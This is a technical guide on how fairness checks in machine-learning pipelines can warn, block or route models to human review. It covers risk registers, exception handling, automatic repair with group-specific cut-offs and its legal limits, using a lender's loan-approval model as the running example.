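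The MLOps Stacks template shows how a trial setting can become permanent. Every day, its example job trains a model to predict taxi fares, validates it and then deploys it. The validation step has `run_mode` set to `dry_run`, and the comparison with a baseline is turned off. The summary does not define `dry_run`, but if the setting works as it does in Gatekeeper, a team that copies the example will deploy models even when they fail validation. Databricks' *Declarative Automation Bundles for MLOps Stacks* describes such a project as following production best practices "out of the box", and its setup steps do not mention `run_mode`.

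### Introducing a check in stages

A team rarely knows q or w when it writes a new check, so it has reason to start with a mode that does little damage. Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* recommends turning on the audit and warn modes at the level the team eventually wants to enforce. If the lender intends to block at 0.10, a trial with a limit of 0.20 would not show how often the check would fail at 0.10. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a similar practice in software that passes a company's requests to language models from several vendors. New controls run in "shadow mode", another name for monitor mode, before they block anything.

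**Observe.** Monthly retraining produces only 12 verdicts a year. The lender can get more by running the check on older models in its registry and on its other models. When it changes an existing rule, it can apply the old and new versions to the same cases and compare the results. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) proposes this for rules that control the actions of AI agents. Before activating a rule, the team inspects every case that the new version would newly allow, deny or send for human review.

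**The lender should compare the check's verdicts with a human reviewer's.** Nobody can judge a 0.13 gap by eye, so the reviewer has to measure it again on a larger sample, look for errors in the data and decide whether the model breaks the requirement, all without knowing the check's verdict. The reviewer should also investigate some models that passed, because otherwise the lender will learn about false alarms but not about missed failures.

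Mohsenzadegan and colleagues show why this comparison is necessary. Their software made no wrongful "allow" decisions in 60,000 artificial test cases. They then locked the software's verdicts on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation and had two people judge the same cases independently, without seeing those verdicts. The two reviewers agreed with each other on every case, but the rule-based systems were more restrictive than they were. In block mode, a check that is stricter than its reviewers produces false blocks.

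**Blocking suits cases that are well understood.** The lender can compare the reviews' estimate of q with the break-even share of 17%. Suppose reviewers confirm 6 of 20 failures. The estimate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%, so q could still be below the break-even share. If they confirm 12 of 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%, and blocking is clearly better. A lender that waits for this stronger evidence is giving priority to avoiding false blocks. If H is very large, the lender may prefer to act on the 30% estimate.

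The lender could start by blocking only for missing results and for very large gaps in groups with plenty of data. It can then extend blocking to smaller gaps, other metrics and other models, repeating the comparison each time.

The table gives conditions for each change of mode. The numbers are examples for the lender to adjust.

| Change | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Monitor to warn | The check produces a result in at least 99 of 100 trial runs. Repeating a run on the same model and data gives the same verdict. The named recipient has time to investigate the expected number of warnings. |
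| Warn to block | The whole interval for q is above the break-even share. The pipeline stops a test model with a known large gap. Someone can answer requests for exceptions within two working days. |
| Block to warn | The interval for q, calculated from the last 20 blocks, no longer lies above the break-even share. Or more than 5% of runs produce no result. Or the lender changes the metric, the data source or the platform. |
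| Warn to monitor | The value of a warning, qwH, falls below the cost of handling it. |

The lender has to measure w while the check is still in warn mode, because once the check blocks, nobody can see what people would have done after a warning alone. The lender can keep estimating q by investigating the models the check blocks.

Demoting a check from blocking to warning or monitoring is a normal part of maintaining it. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends switching rules from deny to warn or dry run when testing new rules or upgrading a platform. But a manager may also demote a check just because it has stopped a particular model. Writing down the conditions for demotion in advance and giving each demotion an end date make this harder. If only one model has a good case for release, it should get an exception, and the check should stay in block mode for the rest.

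When a check no longer justifies blocking, it should usually keep running in warning or monitoring mode. An exemption in Kubernetes skips the audit and warn modes as well as enforcement, so exempt requests leave no record of their violations. If the lender turned off a check in the same way, it would lose the evidence it needs to decide when to start blocking again.

### Stricter modes for riskier models

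H can differ greatly between models that use the same check. In the table, q is 0.3, w is 0.5, D is 10, and handling a warning costs 1.

| What the lender's model decides | H | Loss with a warning | Loss with a block | Value of a warning | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a loan | 100 | 15 | 7 | 15 | Block |
| Who sees an offer for a savings account | 20 | 3 | 7 | 3 | Warn |
| Who gets a reminder about paperless statements | 1 | 0.15 | 7 | 0.15 | Monitor |

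An organisation with many models can sort them into risk tiers instead of estimating H for each one. Nirujan and colleagues describe a framework by Eraganeni and colleagues in which models assessed as higher-risk must go through fairness evaluation, explainability checks and human approval, while lower-risk models have lighter requirements. This leaves reviewers more time for the models that can do the most damage.

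Two proposals differ on how to assign the tiers. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* assigns them by type of risk, with discrimination and safety failures in the top tier and privacy and security in the second. The top tier requires continuous monitoring and quarterly external audits. The savings offers would belong there whenever discrimination is the concern. The paper bases its tiers on rates of non-compliance among AI incidents, which do not measure how much harm a particular model could do.

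*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) also considers the sensitivity of the sector and whether an error can be reversed. Reversibility is useful for the lender to consider because a missed savings offer is easy to send later, but a refused applicant may already have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. The paper also proposes "if-then" triggers, under which a particular pattern of incidents automatically leads to stricter access, independent review or suspension. For example, the savings model could move from warn to block after two confirmed complaints of discrimination.

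Tiers give developers a reason to describe a model as low-risk. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) limits one form of this problem. Its software assigns each case to one of four tiers, "auto", "spot check", "gate" and "hold". It can raise a case above the default tier but never lower it, and the tier is then fixed. But the default is "auto", the least strict, so a risk that the software overlooks gets no extra scrutiny. A lender could instead use the strictest tier as the default for every model that makes decisions about people, and require a signed reason to move a model down.

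### Two limits on one metric

With a single limit, a gap of 0.11 gets the same response as a gap of 0.40. With two limits, the check can warn at the lower and block at the higher. For example, the lender could warn above 0.10 and block above 0.16, which is two standard errors higher for a test set like March's. The table shows how often models with different true gaps would get each result with these limits.

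| True gap | Pass | Warn | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | Almost never |
| 0.10 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 0.13 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 0.16 | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.20 | Almost never | 9% | 91% |

With one blocking limit at 0.10, the lender would stop half of the models whose true gap is exactly 0.10. The second limit reduces that share to about 2%, and the lender still stops most models with a gap of 0.20. However, many models with gaps between 0.10 and 0.16 go live with only a warning.

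The decision rule can justify this arrangement because q and H both tend to be higher for larger gaps. Suppose w is 0.5 and D is 10. If 40% of the failures between the two limits are real and H is 20, the expected loss is 4 from warning and 6 from blocking. If 95% of the failures above the second limit are real and H is 150, the expected loss is about 71 from warning and 0.5 from blocking.

The warning and blocking limits depend on whether 0.10 is a target or a rule. If it is an internal target, the lender can warn at 0.10 and block at a higher value. If the lender's policy or a regulator forbids gaps above 0.10, blocking only at a higher value would let through models that probably break the rule. The lender should then block at 0.10 and warn at a lower value, such as 0.07, to give developers notice while the model still complies.

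Kubernetes lets administrators set a different strictness level for each mode. They can enforce a basic security standard and warn about violations of a stricter one, or enforce an older version of a standard while auditing against the latest. A lender that plans to tighten its limit from 0.10 to 0.05 next year could similarly block at 0.10 now and warn at 0.05. Developers would then see which models would fail the stricter limit before it takes effect.

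### What commercial products do by default

Many organisations build models with AutoML software, which chooses and trains a model automatically. The doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) tested eight such tools, including the commercial platforms DataRobot and Dataiku, on hiring data. It examined the tools from the viewpoint of business users without machine-learning expertise and measured the fairness of the resulting models.

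Only a few of the tools gave visible alerts or explanations about fairness. Most did not let users meaningfully change fairness settings, and few had built-in monitoring for bias after deployment. Yet Narayanan lists DataRobot and Dataiku among the platforms adding features such as bias detection and audit trails. A fairness feature does little for non-experts if they have to know it exists, find it and configure it.

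DataRobot does not measure a deployed model's fairness until a user sets up monitoring, so its default is weaker than monitor mode. According to DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring*, the user has to choose the protected features (such as sex or age group), the favourable outcome, the metric and its threshold. To compare true positive rates, the user also has to supply an identifier that links each prediction to its eventual outcome.

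Once configured, the product has two warning levels, "At Risk" and "Failing". Both send notifications, and the instructions describe no automatic block. The level depends on how many protected features miss the fairness threshold. By default, one feature triggers "At Risk" and two trigger "Failing". This count doesn't reflect how severe the unfairness is. If a lender monitors only sex, its model can never reach "Failing" at the default settings, however large the gap between women and men.

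The wording leaves it unclear when "At Risk" begins. According to one passage, the count must exceed the set value, so at the default setting it would take two features. Another passage refers to the number "required to trigger" a notification, which suggests that one is enough, and it counts protected classes instead of features. A lender can find out by submitting predictions with a known gap and checking whether an alert arrives.

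Changing these values also changes how the product displays the model's entire history. If the lender raises the value for "At Risk" from 1 to 3, past periods that counted as at risk may now appear healthy. The lender should therefore keep a separate record of each original status and the settings that produced it.

### Leaving the decision to people

A person can consider facts that the metric does not include. The credit-risk manager may know that the February model is worse, or that the gap comes from a data error the team has already corrected. People can also choose an option between releasing a model and blocking it. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) proposes six states for a model: deployable, conditional deployment, restricted deployment, remediation required, escalated review and blocked. These states are meant to support human judgement, not to automate the decision.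 The lender could, for example, restrict the March model to small loans and have staff review every refusal.

These intermediate states carry their own risk, because a manager under pressure may find it easier to approve a "conditional deployment" than to openly release a model that failed. The conditions protect applicants only if someone checks that the team meets them.

One argument against relying on people to review failed checks is that their time is limited. If a company has 50 models, retrains each one monthly and runs 20 checks on each, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about 50 false alarms a month. At an hour each, these take up more than a week of one person's work, before any time spent on real failures. Different reviewers may also treat the same gap differently. A manager who is responsible for the launch date has a reason to accept a weak explanation for a gap, but would find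 it harder to dispute a threshold that the company set before training.

Nirujan and colleagues found that many studies acknowledge the need for human review, but fewer provide a concrete way to assign responsibility or build people's decisions into the pipeline.

A pipeline can let a person decide and still hold the model until they do, as the Databricks approval task does. Databricks expects the task to fail on its first run and recommends turning off automatic retries to avoid a longer wait and repeated error messages. In warn mode, by contrast, the model is released even if the manager does nothing, for example because they are on holiday.

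The lender can also reserve human review for uncertain cases. In the system of Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, a rule can allow an action, deny it or send it to a person for review. A denial overrides the other two, and an action that matches no rule goes to review. If the lender applied this scheme to the two limits above, a model with a gap of up to 0.10 would pass, one above 0.16 would be blocked, and one in between would need a named person's written decision. The March model, at 0.13, would go to the credit-risk manager.

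## Risk registers, exceptions and repair after a failed check

A block keeps the March model out of use, but someone still has to find the cause, decide what to do and prove that the problem is gone. The lender tracks this work in a finding, which is a record of one failed check on one model version. The pipeline can create the finding automatically because it already has the version, metric, threshold and evidence. People then add the owner, severity, deadline and decision.

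The table shows how the March finding might look once it is closed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | F-031, opened March 3 by the pipeline |
| Model | Loan approval, version 14, hash 9f2c41 |
| Result | Demographic parity difference 0.13, limit 0.10 |
| Evidence | Metric file, verdict file, test set of 1,000 applicants |
| Linked risk | R-07, unequal approval rates |
| Owner | Credit-risk manager |
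| Severity | High |
| Deadline | April 2 |
| Cause | The cleaning step replaced missing incomes with zero, mostly in group B |
| Decision | Repair the cleaning step and retrain |
| Re-test | Version 15, hash b07e88: gap 0.06 on 4,000 new applicants, interval 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Status | Repaired, closed March 27 |

The deadline matters even though the March model is on hold, because the February model is still deciding applications.

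The re-test uses 4,000 applicants because, with the original 1,000, the interval around 0.06 would run from about 0 to 0.12, which includes the limit. The applicants have to be new because the developers studied the old test set while looking for the cause. Version 15 has to pass every check, since repairing one metric can make another worse.

### Permitted changes of status

If anyone can change a finding to "closed", the record is weak evidence that the problem was fixed. The lender can limit which status changes its software accepts and set a condition for each.

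| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Under repair | The owner has recorded a cause and a plan |
| Open | False alarm | A reviewer outside the development team finds a measurement error, or shows on a larger sample that the model complies |
| Open or under repair | Exception | An authorised person has signed it and set an expiry date |
| Open, under repair or exception | Abandoned | The team has withdrawn the model version |
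| Under repair | Re-test | The team has registered a corrected version |
| Re-test | Repaired | The corrected version passes every check on new data |
| Re-test | Under repair | The corrected version fails a check |
| Exception | Under repair | The exception expires, or the team breaks its conditions |

The statuses "false alarm", "abandoned" and "repaired" close a finding. An exception leaves it open, because the model still breaks the limit. A finding cannot move directly from "under repair" to "repaired", so a developer cannot close it by reporting that the code has changed.

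### Linking findings to the risk register

A finding ends when the lender has dealt with one model version, but the risk remains because April's retraining could produce another gap. The risk register tracks that risk. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, includes a template with twelve fields. NIST designed it for cybersecurity, but it also works for a fairness risk.

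| NIST field | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier, priority | R-07, high |
| Description | A retrained loan model approves group B much less often than group A |
| Category | Fairness |
| Likelihood | 25% per retraining (3 confirmed failures in the last 12) |
| Impact | 1,300 fewer approvals a month in group B than at group A's rate |
| Exposure | 0.25 × 1,300 = 325 approvals a month |
| Response type, description, cost | Mitigate: block models with a gap above 0.10, at about two days of staff time per failure |
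| Owner | Credit-risk manager |
| Status | Open, with F-031 closed on March 27 |

The impact is based on 10,000 applicants a month from group B and a gap of 0.13. Exposure is likelihood multiplied by impact, before the lender responds. If the gate stops nine out of ten such models, the residual risk (what remains after the response) is about 33 approvals a month. NIST suggests keeping the register short and moving details such as dates, assumptions and the people involved to a separate "risk detail record". That record can include the lender's findings.

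When the risk team adds a risk to the register, the pipeline needs a check for it, and when a check fails, the register needs to be updated.

```
# Every night: does each risk have its check?
for risk in register:
    if risk.response == "automated check"
       and risk.check_id not in pipeline.checks:
        alert(risk.owner, "No check covers this risk")

# After every failed check
finding = open_finding(model_hash, check_id, value, limit, evidence)
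risk = register.find(check_id)
if risk exists:
    risk.findings.add(finding)
    risk.status = "Needs review"
else:
    alert(risk_team, "This check has no register entry")
```

If the risk team adds the risk that the model refuses older applicants too often, the nightly job will alert the owner until a developer adds a comparison by age. The second half of the program catches any check that nobody has connected to a risk, and whose failures therefore have no owner.

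A failed check should prompt a review of the risk but should not automatically raise its likelihood, because the failure may be a false alarm. A person should also decide whether to lower a risk's severity. Some risks, such as staff using a model for a purpose it was not built for, have no metric, so their entries need a date for a human review instead of a check.

### The risk registry in Governance-as-Code

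A risk register can also go out of date between model releases. Eight of Paul and Nandy's 43 criteria for the EU's AI Act cover a register that responds to changes in a live system. This register tracks five signals of drift.

| Signal | How the software detects it |
|---|---|
| The answers have changed | It compares the distribution of answers over a rolling 24 hours with an earlier one |
| The document collection has changed | It compares the collection's hash with the one from the last assessment |
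| The standing instructions have changed | It looks for edits in version control |
| An adapter has changed | It detects a new or altered adapter, a small trained add-on that modifies a model's behaviour |
| The model has gained a capability | It runs a set of capability tests every month |

For the first signal, the software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

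KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x)/Q(x) )

The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It measures any change, good or bad, so a person or another test has to judge whether the new answers are worse.

The response depends on the tier of the signal. Tier 1 signals trigger automated robustness tests within 4 hours. Tier 2 signals also trigger a human review of the risk matrix, which ranks risks by likelihood and impact, within 48 hours. A new capability is a tier 3 signal and triggers a full reassessment of whether the system complies with the Act.

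These are deadlines for investigating, and the system can stay in use in the meantime. At 12,000 questions a day, Paul and Nandy's advisory chatbot would give about 2,000 answers in 4 hours and 24,000 in 48 hours. If a change could do serious harm, the company could restore the previous documents or instructions before investigating.

The chatbot's own register listed 14 risks. None covered an ability the model had gained in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a task. The model could now reason through regulatory questions in several steps, so an error in an early step could carry through to the final advice.

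Article 9 of the Act requires providers to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and Paul and Nandy present this as a gap because some capabilities emerge unpredictably. The example is weak support for their argument because the company had trained the model on expert answers for a regulated field, which made better regulatory reasoning a likely result. A rule that every fine-tuning run reopens the register would have prompted someone to consider it. Monthly tests also help, but a new capability can go unnoticed for up to a month, and the tests find only the capabilities that someone thought to test for.

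### Where the practice comes from

US federal agencies have long tracked security weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", which lists each weakness with the planned fix and its dates. CSF Tools' *03.12.02*, an unofficial copy of a NIST security requirement, has organisations update the plan after assessments, audits and continuous monitoring. A failed pipeline check would be one result of such monitoring.

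NIST also publishes a machine-readable form of the plan in OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. According to NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer*, each item contains the risk, the plan for remediation and the status. It can also record three kinds of deviation, which correspond closely to decisions the lender has to make:

- A "false positive" means that the reported weakness is not real.
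- A "risk acceptance" means that the organisation will operate with the weakness, as under an exception.
- A "risk adjustment" changes the assessed severity.

Whenever the contents of an OSCAL file change, the file must get a new identifier and timestamp so that other software can detect the edit. The lender could use the same technique to detect changes to closed findings.

Few companies have adopted OSCAL. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, helped NIST start developing it in 2016. In 2025 FedRAMP handled more than 100 authorizations under its traditional process, and none of the submissions used OSCAL. A White House memorandum, which FedRAMP reproduces, nevertheless gave agencies until July 25, 2026 to ensure that their own tools can read and produce OSCAL or a successor format.

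FedRAMP will also replace the plan itself with a new process, Vulnerability Detection and Response, for traditionally certified cloud services, according to its *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026). The provisional deadline for services already certified is June 1, 2027. The change applies only to FedRAMP's programme. A lender with no federal customers can borrow the plan's structure without adopting the file format.

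Banks have a closer precedent in model-risk management, in which a bank keeps an inventory of its models and independent reviewers test them. Much of the existing advice cites SR 11-7, US guidance from 2011 that the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced on April 17, 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents that regulators withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

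The new guidance describes good documentation as a way to track "recommendations, responses, and exceptions" and to manage repairs. But it has three limits for a lender that wants to use it for fairness checks. It sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a lender following it literally could leave out harm to applicants the lender rejects.

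The UK and Canadian equivalents give more detail on exceptions. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) applies to UK banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial regulator OSFI, applies to all federally regulated financial institutions.

| Guidance | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST risk register | Revision 1, December 2025 | Available for any organisation to use |
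| OSCAL plan of action | NIST's *Plan of Action and Milestones Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index* | Data format |
| US bank guidance | SR 26-2, April 17, 2026 | Not enforceable |
| UK bank guidance | SS1/23, May 2023 | In effect since May 17, 2024 |
| Canadian guideline | E-23 (2027) | Takes effect May 1, 2027 |

### Exceptions

Suppose the lender needs two months to repair the March model, and the February model has a gap of 0.16. Blocking the March model would keep the worse February model in use, so this is a good case for an exception.

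The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* counts several situations as exceptions, including the continued use of a model that persistently breaches its performance limits. Exceptions should be temporary and have senior management's support. For performance breaches, the bank should set a maximum tolerance and apply extra controls, such as closer monitoring or an alternative model. OSFI is more permissive, as it lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating measures or if the people involved justify using it anyway. A lender that wants an effective gate should require both the measures and the justification.

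Developers and the manager responsible for the launch date should be able to request an exception but not grant it. OSFI ties the level of authority needed to approve or exempt a model to its risk rating. The lender could let the head of model risk sign exceptions for low-severity findings and require approval from a committee that includes the compliance department for high-severity ones. Nobody at the lender should be able to grant an exception for a model that breaks the law.

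**Expiry.** The gate can read exceptions as data, so that each covers only what its signatory approved:

```
e = find_exception(model_hash, check_id)
allowed = passed
          or (e exists
              and gap is a number
              and gap <= e.max_gap
              and today <= e.expires)
```

The hash prevents April's model from using March's exception. The `max_gap` value prevents the March model from using it if a new measurement puts the gap at 0.20. But the expiry date in this code affects only new deployments. If the March model goes live on March 10 and its exception expires on April 30, the model can stay live after that date. The lender needs a separate daily job that finds live models with expired exceptions and either switches to an approved model or sends new applications to staff.

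**Compensating measures** should reduce the harm that the failed check tests for. A human review of refusals could help a creditworthy applicant whom the model refuses, but extra logging would not. The March model refuses 302 of every 1,000 applicants, so at ten minutes per refusal, the review would take about 50 hours per 1,000 applicants. Staff should review refusals in both groups, because giving only group B a second chance could raise the same legal problem as a separate cut-off.

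Some organisations need exceptions because they do not control the model. During OSFI's consultation, institutions asked for a grace period to validate a vendor's updates after deployment. According to the letter accompanying OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the regulator refused, but institutions may write an exceptions policy that allows limited, specific uses in advance.

The number of open exceptions shows whether a gate still stops models. For example, a company with many models might have 20 blocks every quarter.

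| Quarter | Blocks | Repaired, abandoned or false alarm | Exceptions granted | Exceptions ended | Open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 21 |

The number of blocks never changes, so the gate would appear to work as before on a dashboard that reported only blocks. But by the third quarter, 75% of the blocked models go live anyway, so for most of them the gate is only a warning that adds paperwork.

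The company cannot tell from the count why this happened. Managers may be giving in to pressure, or the limit may be too strict for the data. The company should read the reasons given for the exceptions and count renewals, because a 30-day exception that is renewed eleven times lasts almost a year. Similarly, the Prudential Regulation Authority says that if a bank keeps manually adjusting a model's output for the same limitation, it should consider whether the model's design is flawed and needs rebuilding.

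### Automatic repair: Narla's study

After a failed fairness check, a pipeline could try to repair the model without waiting for a developer. It could adjust the model's decisions, rerun the check and deploy the result if it passes. Narla tested the adjustment step with Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which leaves the trained model unchanged and chooses a separate cut-off for each group so that the groups' rates become similar. Among the cut-offs that achieve this, it picks those with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on people with a positive outcome and the accuracy on people with a negative one.

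The study covers eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Two use the same law-school records, leaving seven independent sources of data. Narla trained up to three common types of model on each evaluation, for 21 combinations in all, and set the tool to equalise the rate of positive predictions across groups.

| Demographic parity difference before repair | Combinations | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
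|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Narla concludes that the repair tends to help when the initial gap is large and to backfire when the model is already nearly fair. The evidence that it backfires is thin, because it rests on three cases. In one, the gap rose only from 0.018 to 0.019, and the other two come from a single set of agricultural loans. The largest gap after repair in these cases was 0.031, which would still pass a limit of 0.10.

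A repair can also shrink the gap without making the model pass. Of the 14 combinations that started with a gap above 0.2, only 6 ended below 0.10, and 5 of those 6 use the law-school data. Automatic repair would therefore have left most of these models blocked.

Some of the failures came from measuring very small groups. The test set for COMPAS, the criminal-justice data, has 1,235 defendants, of whom seven are Asian and one is Native American. The positive rate for a group of one is always 0% or 100%, so that person can determine the whole gap. Small groups also affected the results on a census dataset, where the repair appeared to widen one model's gap from 0.302 to 0.373. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the repair narrowed that gap from 0.302 to 0.078. Measured this way, the repair helped in 13 of the 14 high-disparity cases instead of 9.

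The remaining failure involved a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and can nearly memorise its training records. The tool had chosen its cut-offs on those records, for which the model's scores were unrealistically good. On data about school students, the gap grew from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the cut-offs on records held back from training, the gap fell to 0.007. The other types of model improved less with held-back records than with training records, so this method is not always better.

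Narla had fixed the random seed of every model, but identical runs at first gave different results because the tool has its own seed. It sometimes chooses at random between two cut-offs to make the groups' rates match. Narla had to set this seed in 22 places before two full runs agreed. Fixing the seed makes the test repeatable, but two applicants from the same group with the same score can still get different decisions by chance, which a lender would struggle to justify to the one it refused.

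**Equal treatment with a serious downside.** The lending results show why a re-test needs more than a fairness metric. Narla compared borrowers from the company Lending Club in four income bands. Before the repair, one model predicted default 2.778 times as often for the lowest band as for the highest, although actual defaults differed by a factor of only 1.44. The repair brought the ratio to 0.973, close to parity.

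It did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from under 4%, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would turn away ten times as many people as before, and a gate that checked only the ratio would let the change through. On the agricultural loans, predicted defaults rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% of borrowers defaulted.

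The fairness constraint may not explain the whole increase. The original models used a standard cut-off, while the tool optimised balanced accuracy, which gives the few defaulters as much weight as the many who repay and so encourages more predictions of default. Narla did not test a model optimised for balanced accuracy without the constraint, so the two effects cannot be separated. The lender's re-test should include overall approval rates and accuracy as well as the gap. On one version of the law-school data, the repair reduced the gap by 96% to 97% for all three models, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for one model and 1.0 for another.

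Narla also ran the tool to target equalized odds. The equalized odds difference shrank in 15 of 21 combinations. In one agricultural model, however, it rose from 0.073 to 0.177, so a model that would have passed a limit of 0.10 before the repair would fail after it. A pipeline should therefore run the tool only after a check has failed, use held-out data and groups of reasonable size, and discard the repair if the re-test fails.

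### A monitor for gaps that return

A repaired model can pass its re-test and become less fair in use. Narla proposes monitoring it with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses that might each seem harmless. In its standard form, with Narla's settings, the score after each observation is

S_new = max(0, S_old + gap − 0.11)

The 0.11 is the 0.10 limit plus 0.01 of slack. An alert fires when the score exceeds 0.1. A gap that stays at 0.13 adds 0.02 to the score at each observation and triggers an alert at the sixth, while a gap of 0.22 triggers one immediately. If the lender measures the gap once a month, a model with March's gap would run for half a year before the alert. The monitor therefore suits slow changes, and the lender still needs an ordinary check for gaps that already exceed the limit.

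Narla tested the monitor on a simulated shift, not on a real system that had changed. Each simulation moved the gap in a straight line from its value after the repair, 60% of the way back to its value before. The 21 models fell into three groups:

- Nine triggered an alert within two observations because the repair had never brought them below 0.10.
- Five met the limit at first and triggered an alert seven or eight observations into the shift. All five use the law-school data.
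- Seven never triggered an alert. In one of them, the gap rose from 0.010 to about 0.13, which breaks the limit, but the simulation ended before enough excess had built up.

Because Narla chose the size of each shift, the results show how the monitor behaves but not how often repaired models deteriorate in practice. Real measurements also contain sampling noise, which can accumulate and trigger a false alarm. With March's standard error of 0.03, a model whose true gap is exactly 0.10 would set off the monitor about once in 70 monthly checks, or once every six years. If the lender split each month's applicants into weekly batches, the standard error would double, and a false alarm would occur about every 11 weeks. Weekly monitoring would need a larger slack or a higher alert level.

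An alert should open a finding, just as a failed pipeline check does. Since the model is already in use, the owner also has to decide at once whether to withdraw it.

### Where group-specific cut-offs may be unlawful

ThresholdOptimizer needs each person's group as an input when it makes a decision, so it treats people differently by group even when the aim is to reduce discrimination.

US law is clearest on hiring. Since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Title VII has banned employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban could well apply to an employer that uses a model's score to select applicants.

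The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. A lender that required a score of 620 from men and 600 from women would be treating applicants differently by sex. The removal of the "effects test" from Regulation B in 2026 does not change this, because that test concerned neutral rules with unequal results. Regulation B also generally stops lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex for an ordinary personal loan, so the lender may not have the information the tool needs.

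Narla leaves open whether the repair would be lawful in any particular use. The two lending evaluations group borrowers by income and by type of business, neither of which is a protected characteristic under the Act. They therefore provide little evidence about the legal risk of applying the same method to race or sex.

In the EU, equal-treatment law covers access to goods and services, including financial services. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different premiums. The exception in Article 4a of the AI Act covers the processing of sensitive data. It does not by itself permit a different cut-off for each group, and a lender would need separate legal advice on using one.

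Other repairs carry less legal risk because the finished model applies one rule to everyone. The lender can correct faulty records, as in finding F-031, collect better information about income, or remove an input that adds little accuracy but widens the gap. It can also train several models and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that predict about equally well. Reweighting the training data is less certain legally because the developers use group membership to build the model, even though the model doesn't use it to decide applications. The team should therefore record its method in the finding, and a lawyer should approve any use of a protected characteristic before the re-test.

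## How blocking changes what developers do

Few studies directly measure how developers behave once a fairness gate can block their model. Researchers have counted how often developers use fairness tools, but the best measurements of the effects of blocking come from other areas, such as bug-finding software and drug prescribing.

The review by Nirujan and colleagues shows how little direct evidence there is. They searched six databases for studies that put responsible-AI principles into practice in production pipelines. The search returned 2,590 records, of which 29 passed screening. They found 11 more studies by following citations and four in recent conference programmes, for a total of 44. Few of these follow a mechanism through long use in production. Developers take months to learn what a gate blocks and adapt to it, so a short test of a prototype cannot capture how their behaviour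 changes.

Choosing the 44 studies also took a lot of judgement. Two of the reviewers independently decided which full texts to include, and their agreement was 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair of reviewers might have chosen a different set.

### How rarely projects run these checks

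One of the 44 studies looks at the tools developers choose. In *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026) examined eight open-source tools for managing machine-learning projects. They analysed 969 repositories, after removing tutorials, projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars and projects not written in Python. Nirujan and colleagues describe the study as an analysis of 53,925 repositories, which is the number before this filtering. The table shows five of the eight tools. A GitHub workflow is an automated sequence of steps, so it is a natural place for a gate.

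| Tool | Main purpose | Projects using it in their code | Projects running it in a GitHub workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | Tracking experiments | 447 | 2 |
| MLflow | Tracking experiments | 400 | 8 |
| Prefect | Organising the pipeline | 79 | 10 |
| Evidently AI | Testing data and models | 23 | 1 |
| Deepchecks | Testing data and models | 5 | 0 |

Only one project ran either of the two testing tools in a workflow. A developer can start tracking experiments with a few lines of code, but a testing tool is useful only after someone has decided what to test and what counts as a failure. Another reason, according to Zampetti and colleagues, may be that open-source projects seldom reach the stage of production where such checks matter most. Companies' private pipelines may contain more gates, but the study could not count them.

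Fairness is a minor concern even in projects that use responsible-AI software. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) counted 5,733 calls to responsible-AI libraries in the 85 projects they studied. Of these calls, 5,120 were for privacy and 118 (2.1%) were for fairness. Of 382 issues sampled from the projects' discussions, 31 concerned any responsible-AI principle. Since the projects did not log their fairness metrics, even monitor mode would be a change for most of them.

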